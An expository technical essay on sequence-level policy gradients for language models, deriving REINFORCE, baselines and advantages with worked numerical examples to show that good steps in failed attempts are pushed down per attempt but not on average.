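# Whether sequence-level policy gradients penalize good steps in failed trajectories

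## How one score for a whole answer becomes an update to every token

Reinforcement learning methods train a model by scoring its behaviour and changing the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply them to large language models that have already learned to predict text. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters. The grader may be a program that checks the result or a second model that predicts human preferences. Developers usually use policy-gradient methods, which use a sample of scored answers to estimate the direction in parameter space that raises the average score, then move the parameters a small step in that direction.

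The score applies to the whole answer, but the model's parameters govern only the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The simplest policy-gradient methods multiply every token's update by the same number. If a solution contains forty sound lines and one arithmetic slip that makes the final result wrong, the update lowers the probability of the sound lines along with the slip. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem, gives an example from models that use software tools over many turns, in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang puts the length of answers at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems, 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, and routinely 100,000 or more for tool-using models.

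Whether this does lasting harm depends on whether the error is bias or variance. Bias is an error in the average update, and more data doesn't remove it. Variance is scatter around that average, and it shrinks as samples accumulate. Determining which one is present requires writing out the update.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, together called the *prefix*, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one, and appends it. It repeats this until it samples a special end token or reaches a length limit. A *step* is the choice the model makes at a prefix. It is usually a single token, but a short run of tokens, such as one line of algebra, can count as one step when dividing it further would make no difference. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the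 last token. The *policy* is the model itself, viewed as a rule that turns a prefix into probabilities for the next token.

In symbols, let $x$ be the prompt, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ the answer, $s_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$ the prefix at step $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

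Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set this up as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model in reinforcement learning, with the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. Text makes an unusually simple case of it. The next state is just the old prefix with one more token attached, so all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. (Once a model calls tools or browses the web, the environment adds randomness of its own.)

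The *outcome reward* $R(x,y)$ is a single score for the finished trajectory, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Han and Hu assign all of $R$ to the end token and zero reward to every earlier token.

A small example is enough to carry most of the argument. At the first step of some problem the model chooses between two openings, G and B, with probability 0.5 each. It then writes the rest of the solution, which may go well or badly. After G it succeeds 40% of the time, after B 10% of the time, so its success rate on the prompt is 0.25. Out of 100 attempts one would expect these counts:

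| First step | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

So 60% of the attempts that contain G fail, and 40% of all failures contain G.

### From expected reward to REINFORCE

Training tries to maximize the expected reward, which is the reward of each possible answer weighted by the probability that the model writes it:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

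(Strictly, $J$ also averages over prompts; a single prompt keeps the notation short.) In the example $J=0.25$. To increase $J$ by small steps one needs its gradient, the vector that records how $J$ responds to a small change in each parameter. The reward of a given answer does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

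This expression is correct but useless as it stands. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, and, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, the sum does not have the form of an average over the model's own answers, so sampling answers does not directly estimate it. An identity from calculus repairs this. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, hence $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting puts the probability back in front of each term:

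$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

We can now estimate the gradient by sampling. We let the model write some answers, multiply each answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and average the results. Taking the gradient of the logarithm divides the probability's gradient by $\pi$. This corrects for likely answers appearing more often in the sample, so an answer does not gain merely from being frequent.

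The computer scientist Ronald Williams named this estimator REINFORCE. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) worked with small networks of randomly firing units rather than language models, but he also covered the case relevant here, an episode of several time steps with one reward at the end.

The step from answers to tokens needs no further assumption. The probability of an answer is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

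$$\hat g=R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\hat g$ is the estimate from one sampled answer, and each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the *score function* of a token, the direction in parameter space that makes this token more likely at this prefix. The reward is outside the sum, so it multiplies every term equally. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the usual implementation, which takes about two lines of code. The code adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, multiplies the total by one number for the answer, and computes the gradient by automatic differentiation.

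A policy gradient can treat the whole answer as a single action or treat each token as an action. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends the first, on the ground that no partial answer ever earns a true reward. The second multiplies each token's score function by the sum of the rewards that arrive from that token onward. If the only reward, $R$, comes at the end, that sum is $R$ for every token, so the two estimators are the same expression, equal for each sampled answer and not only on average. Treating tokens as separate actions therefore does not assign credit more finely in this case. The machine-learning researcher Eric Jang had suggested on a podcast that it gives higher variance, but *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) withdraws the claim and gives this derivation.

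The descriptions give different estimators when some rewards arrive before the answer is finished. The one-action estimator then multiplies a token's score function by rewards from before the token existed, which the token cannot have influenced. Shen and colleagues show that those earlier rewards contribute nothing to the average gradient, and Jang concludes that including them makes the estimate noisier. Training on human preferences is a mild case of this, since developers often apply a small penalty at each token for drifting away from the original model. Lambert notes that many set-ups for reasoning tasks turn this penalty off, leaving only the outcome reward.

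What an update does to a single choice is easy to compute. A model first produces a raw number for each token, its *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Let $w$ be the weight on the sampled token's score function (so far $w=R$), and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of each update. A derivation in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) then gives the change in the logit $z_j$ of each token $j$:

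$$\Delta z_j=\eta\,w\left(\mathbf{1}\{j=y_t\}-\pi_\theta(j\mid s_t)\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{j=y_t\}$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. A positive weight raises the sampled token's logit, by more if the token was unlikely, and lowers the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities. A negative weight reverses these directions. In the example, after the model samples G, the logit of G changes by $0.5\,\eta w$ and the logit of B by $-0.5\,\eta w$. The formula treats the logits at each prefix as independent of those at other prefixes, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prefix, so an update at one prefix also affects the logits at others.

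### Baseline, advantage, bias and variance

With rewards of 0 and 1 the formula above has a perhaps surprising feature. A failed answer has $R=0$, its weight is zero, and it changes nothing. Failures start to push tokens down only when one subtracts a number $b$, the *baseline*, from the reward:

$$\hat g=\left(R(x,y)-b\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Practitioners subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward to reduce noise. If $b$ is the success rate of 0.25, a successful attempt has weight $0.75$ and a failed one $-0.25$. A failed attempt that began with G therefore lowers the logit of G by $0.125\,\eta$, and a successful one raises it by $0.375\,\eta$. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled step, because the score function averages to zero over the policy's own choices at a prefix. A common way to meet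 this condition is to sample several answers to the same prompt and use the mean reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one.

The *advantage* of a step measures how much the step changes the prospects of success. It takes two expectations, both under the current policy. The value $V(s)$ is the expected reward from prefix $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward from the same prefix if the next step is $a$ and the model continues as usual. The advantage is the difference:

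$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

At the start of the example, $V$ is 0.25 and $Q$ is 0.4 for G and 0.1 for B, so the advantages are $0.15$ and $-0.15$. The average of the advantages at a prefix, weighted by the probabilities of the steps, is always zero because $V$ is the same weighted average of the $Q$ values.

Confusingly, papers and code also use the word "advantage" for $R-b$, the number that multiplies a whole answer. This number is a noisy measurement taken at the end of one trajectory. In the example, it is $-0.25$ for a failed attempt, whichever opening the model chose. The advantage of G, as the formula defines it, is $0.15$ whether the attempt fails or succeeds, because it depends on the step and the policy, not on how one attempt turned out.

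Two algorithms that build on this estimator dominate the literature on language models. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually estimates an advantage for each token with a second network, called a critic. It reuses samples from a slightly older policy and clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities to keep the policy from moving too far at once. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and, in the form that *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) uses, gives every token of an answer the weight $(R-\text{group mean})/\text{group standard deviation}$.

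Bias and variance can now have exact definitions. For an estimator $\hat g$ of the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$,

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-\nabla_\theta J(\theta),\qquad \text{variance}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\hat g-\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2\right]$$

Averaging $n$ independent samples divides the variance by $n$ but does not change the bias. Using a critic's prediction in place of the actual reward reduces variance but can add bias. The reward at the end of a sampled answer is an unbiased but noisy estimate of how promising a prefix was, because it also depends on luck in the remaining tokens. A critic's prediction for the same prefix varies much less, but if the critic is wrong about that kind of prefix, it is wrong in the same direction each time, and more samples do not help. Bias also depends on the objective, and Han and Hu show that an estimator can be unbiased for the gradient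 of one objective but biased for that of a closely related one.

Williams proved that when every parameter has the same learning rate, the average update of REINFORCE with one reward at the end equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward, so it is unbiased in the sense just defined. He also reported that this version had been especially slow in his simulations, which did not surprise him because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, likewise wrote that REINFORCE finds an unbiased estimate of the gradient but learns much more slowly than methods that also learn a value function.

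## What "good step" and "penalize" can mean

Williams proved that REINFORCE is unbiased, which is a property of the average update. Most complaints about whole-answer credit are about a single attempt, and few include a definition of a good step. Whether a complaint contradicts the proof depends on whether it is about the average update or a single attempt, and on what "good" means.

### The complaint

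Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made the complaint in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagines a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the correct answer. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three attempts, including those in wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts went well, but training applies a single number to the whole attempt, which is perhaps a minute of work.

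Karpathy's examples are bad steps in successful attempts. Good steps in failed attempts are the reverse case, and he notes that the same reward can also downweight a trajectory. He expects the reply that the estimator has high variance, and his answer, "it's just noisy", means the same thing in statistical terms. Noise with no preferred direction averages out, and Karpathy does not claim that the average points the wrong way. He objects to how little a model learns from each attempt.

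Several 2026 papers apply the complaint directly to failures. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MeM*, train coding agents that decide when to compress their own history, and write that GRPO may wrongly penalize appropriate actions in failed attempts because it uses only the final outcome. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train models that write code to crop or enlarge an image, and describe correct reasoning being penalized when a misleading crop later leads to a wrong answer. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBSD*, observe that a web-search agent may gather useful evidence in an attempt that fails. They call the final reward weak and noisy, which again describes variance. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives the smallest example, two attempts at a two-step arithmetic problem. Both contain the correct intermediate result 20, but one ends in a wrong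 answer, and the update from that attempt lowers the probability of the 20.

All four statements accurately describe the update from one failed attempt. So does a theorem on "uniform token-level credit" by Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Under the theorem, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same weight, since neither the reward nor the group mean depends on the token's position. Mishra and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment, but the theorem does not imply that good steps lose probability. Earlier in the paper, they describe the final reward as an unbiased, high-variance sample of $Q$, the expected reward after a step.

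### Pushed down once, or pushed down on average

A failed attempt penalizes all of its steps in the sense that its update lowers their probabilities. In the running example, the update from each of the 30 failures that contain opening G lowers G's probability.

Training penalizes a step *on average* only if the step loses probability when all attempts are counted, including those in which the model chose a different step. By this measure, training favours G. The 20 successes that began with G raise its probability, and so do the 45 failures that began with B, because lowering the probability of one option raises that of the other. Together, these increases outweigh the decreases from the other attempts.

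The difference matters for the most concrete evidence in this literature. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns, and estimated how many of the penalized search steps were good. They could not check each step for correctness, so they counted a search step with a negative weight as likely correct if every document it retrieved had also turned up in a successful attempt at the same question. For Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of the penalized steps passed this test.

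Wu, Xie and colleagues conclude that the reward signal suffers from "bias", but the count does not establish statistical bias. In the running example, G makes up 40% of the penalized openings, yet the average update raises its probability. A noisy but unbiased estimator would also produce a large share of good steps among the penalized ones. Showing bias would require comparing the average push on a step with the push from the true gradient.

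One paper does make a claim about the average. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PORTool*, consider a *necessary* step, one without which the model never reaches a correct answer, and prove that a GRPO-style update can lower its probability in expectation. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt contains the step and $q$ the success rate of the attempts that do. Let $L_c$, $L_w$ and $L_\neg$ be the average of one divided by the answer's length, taken over successes with the step, failures with the step, and attempts without it. The step loses probability if

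$$(1-pq)\,L_c< p\left((1-q)\,L_w-L_\neg\right)$$

The condition depends on length because this version of GRPO divides each answer's update by its number of tokens, which gives tokens in short answers more weight. If all answers have the same length, the condition reduces to $1-pq<-pq$, which is never true. It can hold when the failures that contain the step are much shorter than all other attempts. With $p=0.5$, $q=0.4$ and 1,000 tokens for every other attempt, those failures would have to be shorter than about 230 tokens. The bias in the theorem is therefore real, but it comes from dividing by length. Giving every token of an answer the same reward is not enough to produce it.

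The appendix also records a correction to the proof, which originally included only attempts that contain the necessary step. The revised proof adds the attempts without it, because penalizing a competing step tends to raise the probability of the necessary one. Complaints based only on failed attempts that contain a good step omit this effect too.

### Correct, helpful and optimal steps

A "good" step can mean three things. A step is *correct* if it is logically valid, which a mathematician could check without knowing anything about the model. It is *helpful* if it has a positive advantage under the current model. It is *optimal* if no other step would give a better chance of success to a solver that continues as well as possible from any prefix.

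A step often has some of these properties but not others. An ideal solver could finish a problem as reliably from a clumsy opening as from an elegant one. Both openings would then be optimal, though the current model may do far better with one of them. A wrong turn is incorrect, but it can still be helpful if the model usually notices the mistake and is then more likely to find the right route. Some of the wrong turns in Karpathy's successful attempts may be helpful in this way. If so, an update that raises their probability is not a mistake when the goal is to maximize expected reward.

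The papers also use different tests for whether a step is good. In the arithmetic example, the 20 is correct, and a separate teacher model gives it a probability above 0.9. Feng and colleagues interrupt the model just before it runs its code, make it answer immediately, and count a right answer in favour of the earlier reasoning. Neither test measures how often the current model would go on to succeed.

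Tian and colleagues come closest to doing so. They compare the probability of a turn $a$ when the model has seen the verified answer $y^*$ with its probability when the model has not. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(a\mid s,y^*)}{p(a\mid s)}=\frac{p(y^*\mid s,a)}{p(y^*\mid s)}$$

where $s$ is the prefix. If only $y^*$ earns a reward of 1, and the probabilities describe what the current model would go on to write, the right-hand side is $Q(s,a)/V(s)$. Its logarithm is positive exactly when the advantage is positive. In the running example it is about $0.47$ for G and $-0.92$ for B. In practice Tian and colleagues estimate the left-hand side by putting the answer in the model's prompt, and a model so prompted may not match the exact conditional probability.

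Plain REINFORCE follows the helpful sense of "good step". On average it pushes each step in the direction of its advantage, because the part of the reward common to all choices at a prefix cancels and leaves only the advantage. Whether a step is correct or optimal affects the update only through the model's own success rate.

### A valid method the model can rarely finish

Suppose B is a sound general method that requires long, delicate algebra, and G is a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from a few small cases. The success rates are as before, 10% after B and 40% after G. B is correct and would be optimal for an ideal solver, but its advantage is $-0.15$, so training penalizes it on average.

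The objective is the expected reward, and a model that always chose G would succeed 40% of the time instead of 25%, so the gradient points towards G even without estimation error. More samples make the update follow the gradient more closely. For a developer who dislikes this result, the problem is the objective, which rewards right answers regardless of how the model reached them.

The verdict on B applies only to the current model. The sign can change if the model gets better at the algebra, perhaps through practice on other problems. The numbers below assume that the two openings are still equally likely and G is still at 40%.

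| Success rate after B | Overall success rate | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | +0.25 |

The change of sign may come too late to matter. While the advantage is negative, training makes B rarer, so the model has few chances to practice B or succeed with it. Once only 1 attempt in 100 starts with B, a group of eight answers contains no example of it about 92% of the time. The gradient correctly gives the small change that raises the current success rate, but it doesn't include what the model might gain by learning to use B well.

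Feng and colleagues deliberately depart from the objective in a similar situation. If the model would have answered wrongly without its image tool and still answers wrongly with it, they do not apply the final-answer penalty to the tool call or the reasoning after it, so that the model keeps trying the tool on hard questions. Some of these calls may have a negative advantage. Exempting them from the penalty is a choice to encourage exploration, and would be even if the advantage were known exactly.

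### Steps the model is sure of

Critics often describe a long solution in which dozens of sound lines lose probability because of one mistake. How much they lose depends on how certain the model was of each token. If the model chose a token with probability $p$, the update to that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so it is fifty times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$. At $p=1$ the score function is zero, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient, whatever the outcome. Its advantage is also zero because there is no alternative to compare it with.

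Earlier lines nearly determine much of the text in a sound derivation, such as a term copied from one line to the next. The larger updates fall on tokens where the model had several plausible options, and many of those options differ in wording. Lowering the probability of one phrasing of a valid step raises the probability of the others, so a token can become less likely without making the step it expresses much less likely.

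A finding by Wu, Xie and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their search agents open every turn with the same marker, in both good and bad attempts, and its probability fluctuated widely under the conflicting updates. They moved the marker into the prompt, where training no longer acts on it. If the model had written the marker with probability exactly 1, updates at the marker's own position could not have changed that probability. So either the probability was below 1, or updates at other positions changed it through shared parameters.

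### A correct step before an unrelated slip

A model may also choose the right approach and then drop a minus sign twenty lines later. The update from that failed attempt penalizes the approach, even though the approach had nothing to do with the error. The single update and the average can differ most in cases like this.

The slip is unrelated only if it is just as likely after any other choice the model could have made at that prefix. Suppose such slips spoil half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The success rate then falls from 40% to 20% after G and from 10% to 5% after B. The advantages shrink from $\pm 0.15$ to $\pm 0.075$ but keep their signs, so training still favours G on average, though more slowly. However, 80% of attempts containing G now fail, up from 60%, and G's share of penalized openings rises from 40% to about 46%.

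This fits another finding by Wu, Xie and colleagues, that likely-correct steps were penalized more often in the early turns of a search than in the later ones. An early step has more turns after it in which something can go wrong. The pattern shows that the signal for early steps is weak, but that signal could still point in the right direction on average.

If the slip is more likely after the correct step than after its alternatives, for instance because the correct method needs more algebra, then the slip is related to the step. The added risk reduces the current model's chance of success with that method, so the step can have a negative advantage for the same reason as the difficult method above. A single failed attempt looks the same whether or not the slip is related to the step. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated attempts from the same prefix, some with the step and some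 without it.

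## The credit a step receives in expectation

REINFORCE makes this comparison implicitly, because training sums the updates from every attempt that reaches a given prefix, whichever step the model takes there. Writing out this sum shows how much credit a step receives in expectation.

### From the weight to the advantage

Take one prefix $s$ and one step $a$, and consider all the attempts in which the model takes $a$ at $s$. In each of them the step's score function has the weight $R-b$. The rewards differ because the model continues differently each time, but their average is $Q(s,a)$ by definition. The average weight on the step is therefore

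$$\mathbb{E}\left[R-b\mid s,a\right]=Q(s,a)-b$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, $Q(s,a)$ is the success rate after the step, so the average weight is positive if that rate exceeds $b$.

The average weight does not yet determine what happens to the step, because attempts that take a different step at $s$ also change its probability. The policy takes each step with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, so the average update from prefix $s$, once the model has reached it, is

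$$g(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\left(Q(s,a)-b\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The identity $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$ turns this into two sums:

$$g(s)=\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;-\;b\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The second sum is zero. The probabilities of all the possible steps add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their total cannot change:

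$$\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

This proves that the baseline has no effect on the average update. The proof does not use the size of $b$, only the fact that $b$ is the same number whichever step the model takes at $s$. Any other number with that property would also drop out, including the value $V(s)$ of the prefix. Putting $V(s)$ in place of $b$ gives

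$$g(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The average weight $Q(s,a)-b$ is therefore the sum of $A(s,a)$ and $V(s)-b$. The second term is the same for every choice at the prefix, so its contributions to the expected gradient cancel. The first term is the step's expected credit.

Williams proved baseline invariance in the same way. He separated the average update into a reward term and a baseline term, and showed that the baseline term vanishes because the derivatives of the probabilities sum to zero. To extend the result to an episode of several steps, he imagined a separate copy of the network for each step, all with the same parameters. The one-step theorem applies to each copy, and summing the results over the copies gives the theorem for the whole episode.

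Williams required a baseline that does not depend on any of the outputs in the episode. Sutton and colleagues relaxed this condition by showing that one can add any function of the state without changing the gradient. For text, the baseline for a token may therefore depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, but not on the token itself or, in general, on later tokens, since the sampled token influences those.

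To get the complete average update, multiply each $g(s)$ by $d(s)$, the probability that an attempt passes through prefix $s$, and add up the results. This gives the policy gradient theorem of Sutton and colleagues:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

They point out that the formula has no term for changes in $d(s)$. One might expect such a term, because a change to an early step also changes which prefixes the model reaches later. Their proof shows where that effect went. Write $sa$ for the prefix $s$ with token $a$ attached. If the only reward comes at the end, $Q(s,a)=V(sa)$ for every token except the end token, and the product rule gives

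$$\nabla_\theta V(s)=\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta V(sa)$$

The last term contains the same kind of gradient one token later, so we can expand it by the same rule until every branch reaches an end token, where the reward no longer depends on the parameters. This leaves one sum of the form $\sum_a Q\,\nabla\pi$ for each prefix, weighted by the probability of reaching that prefix. The $Q$ of an early step already includes the step's later consequences.

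The theorem holds even though long prefixes almost never occur twice in training. It concerns the average over all the attempts the model could have written, and each attempt gives an unbiased estimate of that average. In practice, the noise averages out across many similar prefixes, because they share parameters, rather than at each prefix separately.

### What the gradient does to a logit

The formula becomes simpler for the logits. Sampling step $a$ moves the logit of step $j$ in proportion to $\mathbf{1}\{j=a\}-\pi_\theta(j\mid s)$. Weighting this by the advantages, and using the fact that they average to zero at a prefix, gives

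$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\left(\mathbf{1}\{j=a\}-\pi_\theta(j\mid s)\right)=\pi_\theta(j\mid s)\,A(s,j)$$

The average update to a step's logit therefore has the same sign as the step's advantage. This average is also proportional to the step's probability, so the logit of a helpful step that the model rarely takes rises slowly.

With three or more options, an option's probability can fall even when its logit rises. Suppose a model chooses among three openings with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their success rates are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. The overall success rate is 0.45, so the second opening has an advantage of $+0.03$. Its logit rises by $0.003\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, but the first opening's logit rises by $0.04\,\eta$, and the second opening loses about $0.0025\,\eta$ of probability. An update along the exact gradient would have the same effect, so the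 loss is not due to estimation error. With only two options, the one with the positive advantage always gains probability.

### The running example, split by outcome

In the running example, G succeeds 40% of the time and B 10%. With the baseline at 0.25, the average weights are

$$\text{G: }\;0.4\times0.75-0.6\times0.25=+0.15$$

$$\text{B: }\;0.1\times0.75-0.9\times0.25=-0.15$$

These expected credits equal the advantages exactly because the baseline happens to equal the value of the prompt. Of the attempts that contain G, 60% push its probability down. G's average credit is still positive because a success pushes its probability up three times as strongly as a failure pushes it down.

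The attempts that begin with B also move G's logit. The next table shows how much each group of attempts contributes to the average gradient on that logit, leaving out the learning rate.

| First step | Outcome | Share of attempts | Push on G's logit in one attempt | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Success | 0.20 | +0.375 | +0.07500 |
| G | Failure | 0.30 | −0.125 | −0.03750 |
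| B | Success | 0.05 | −0.375 | −0.01875 |
| B | Failure | 0.45 | +0.125 | +0.05625 |
| All | | 1.00 | | +0.07500 |

One can check the total without policy-gradient theory. If the model chooses G with probability $p$, its success rate is $0.1+0.3p$, whose derivative with respect to $p$ is 0.3. The derivative of $p$ with respect to G's logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$. The derivative of the success rate with respect to G's logit is therefore $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$.

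Adding the rows by outcome, the successes contribute about $+0.056$ and the failures about $+0.019$. So the failures, taken together, *raise* the logit of G, even though each failure that contains G lowers it. The reason is that G makes up 40% of the openings among failures but 50% of the openings the policy chooses. Failures contain B more often than the policy's own choices do, so penalizing all failures equally hurts B more than it hurts G. In symbols, the contribution of the failures is

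$$-b\;P(\text{fail})\left(P(\text{G}\mid\text{fail})-\pi_\theta(\text{G})\right)=-0.25\times0.75\times(0.4-0.5)\approx+0.019$$

The same thing happens for every parameter of the model, not just for this logit. The score function of a whole answer averages to zero over all answers. Its average must therefore split into a part from successes and a part from failures that are equal and opposite. When rewards are 0 or 1, the part from successes is $\nabla_\theta J$, because it is the average of the score function multiplied by the reward. The part from failures is then $-\nabla_\theta J$. Multiplying the two parts by their weights, $1-b$ and $-b$, gives

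$$\text{successes: }(1-b)\,\nabla_\theta J,\qquad\text{failures: }b\,\nabla_\theta J$$

With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, the average update from failures points in exactly the same direction as the average update from successes. The baseline sets how much each group contributes. At 0.25, failures contribute a quarter of the gradient. The next table shows the effect of other baselines in the example.

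| Baseline | Push on G's logit from one failure that contains G | Contribution of all successes | Contribution of all failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.500 | +0.150 | −0.075 | +0.075 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.075 | 0 | +0.075 |
| 0.25 | −0.125 | +0.056 | +0.019 | +0.075 |
| 0.5 | −0.250 | +0.038 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| 1 | −0.500 | 0 | +0.075 | +0.075 |

With a baseline of 0, a good step in a failed attempt receives no penalty. With a baseline of 1, successful attempts produce no update, and all learning comes from lowering the probability of steps in failed attempts. With a baseline of $-1$, a failed attempt raises the probability of its own steps. G gains at the same average rate in all three cases.

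The size of the penalty on a good step in a failed attempt therefore depends on the baseline subtracted from the reward. A developer can remove the penalty by setting the baseline to 0, which changes the noise in the updates but not their average.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation depends on four assumptions, and training methods for language models often violate at least one. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states most of these assumptions for models that learn from a single attempt per prompt.

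A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only when the samples come from the policy being updated, because only then does the score function average to zero. Suppose a sampler picks G 60% of the time while the policy being updated gives it a probability of 50%, and nothing corrects for the difference. The average gradient on G's logit is then 0.1 with a baseline of 0 and 0.05 with a baseline of 0.5, whereas the true value is 0.075.

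Such a mismatch can arise even when training doesn't reuse old samples. Many text generators discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which changes the actual probabilities but not necessarily the ones the training code computes. Chen and colleagues turn this truncation off and sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At the first update, their code also recomputes the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens and stops the run if they do not match the recorded ones. Methods that deliberately reuse older samples correct for the mismatch with importance ratios, but clipping those ratios can change a step's credit.

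**The weight depends on the step only through the reward.** A baseline can meet this condition even if it fits the prompt badly. Chen and colleagues use the mean reward of all earlier attempts, most of them at other prompts, and add the current batch to that mean only after computing the batch's weights. They prove that a single attempt with this baseline gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. GRPO's group mean does not quite meet the condition, because that mean includes the reward of the answer being weighted. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, put the resulting bias at order $1/N$ for a group of $N$ answers.

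Factors that multiply the weight can do more damage. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) points out in *ARCA* that dividing an answer's credit equally among its $T$ tokens differs from the standard estimator by a factor of $1/T$. Such a factor can differ between steps for reasons other than the reward, which is how the necessary step in *PORTool* could lose probability on average.

Chen and colleagues deliberately break this premise. For each token in a finished attempt, they measure how much the model's prediction changes when it is also given the rest of the attempt and the verifier's report. They give larger weights to tokens with larger changes. Because these weights depend on what the model wrote later, the baseline term is no longer guaranteed to cancel. They acknowledge that their proof covers only the unweighted estimator, and describe the weighted version as optimizing a surrogate objective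 in place of the expected reward.

**The reward is the one the developer wants.** In the derivation, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of whatever number the grader returns. If a grader wrongly accepted a third of the failed solutions that begin with B, B's measured success rate would be 0.4, the same as G's, and training would no longer favour either opening. The estimator would still be unbiased, but it would be estimating the gradient of the wrong objective. Chen and colleagues add the condition that the grader must not depend on the parameters being trained. If it did, the gradient would include a term for the derivative of the reward, which REINFORCE leaves out.

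The claim concerns one update at fixed parameters and does not guarantee where a long sequence of updates will end. Williams gives a counterexample in which a learner has two actions, rewards of 0 and 1, and a baseline of 0. On average, the learner always moves towards the better action, and with probability 1 it eventually settles on a single action, but it has some chance of settling on the worse one. He compares this to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers. A walk that starts midway between barriers ten steps apart, and moves towards the correct one 60% of the time, still ends at the wrong one about 12% of the time.

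The choice of baseline affects this risk but not the average update. Williams considers two actions with fixed positive rewards. With a baseline of 0, each update makes the sampled action more likely, even if it is the worse one, so an unlucky run of samples can make the policy settle on it. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update favours the better action. In the running example, the rewards after each opening are random, so no baseline can make every update favour the better opening.

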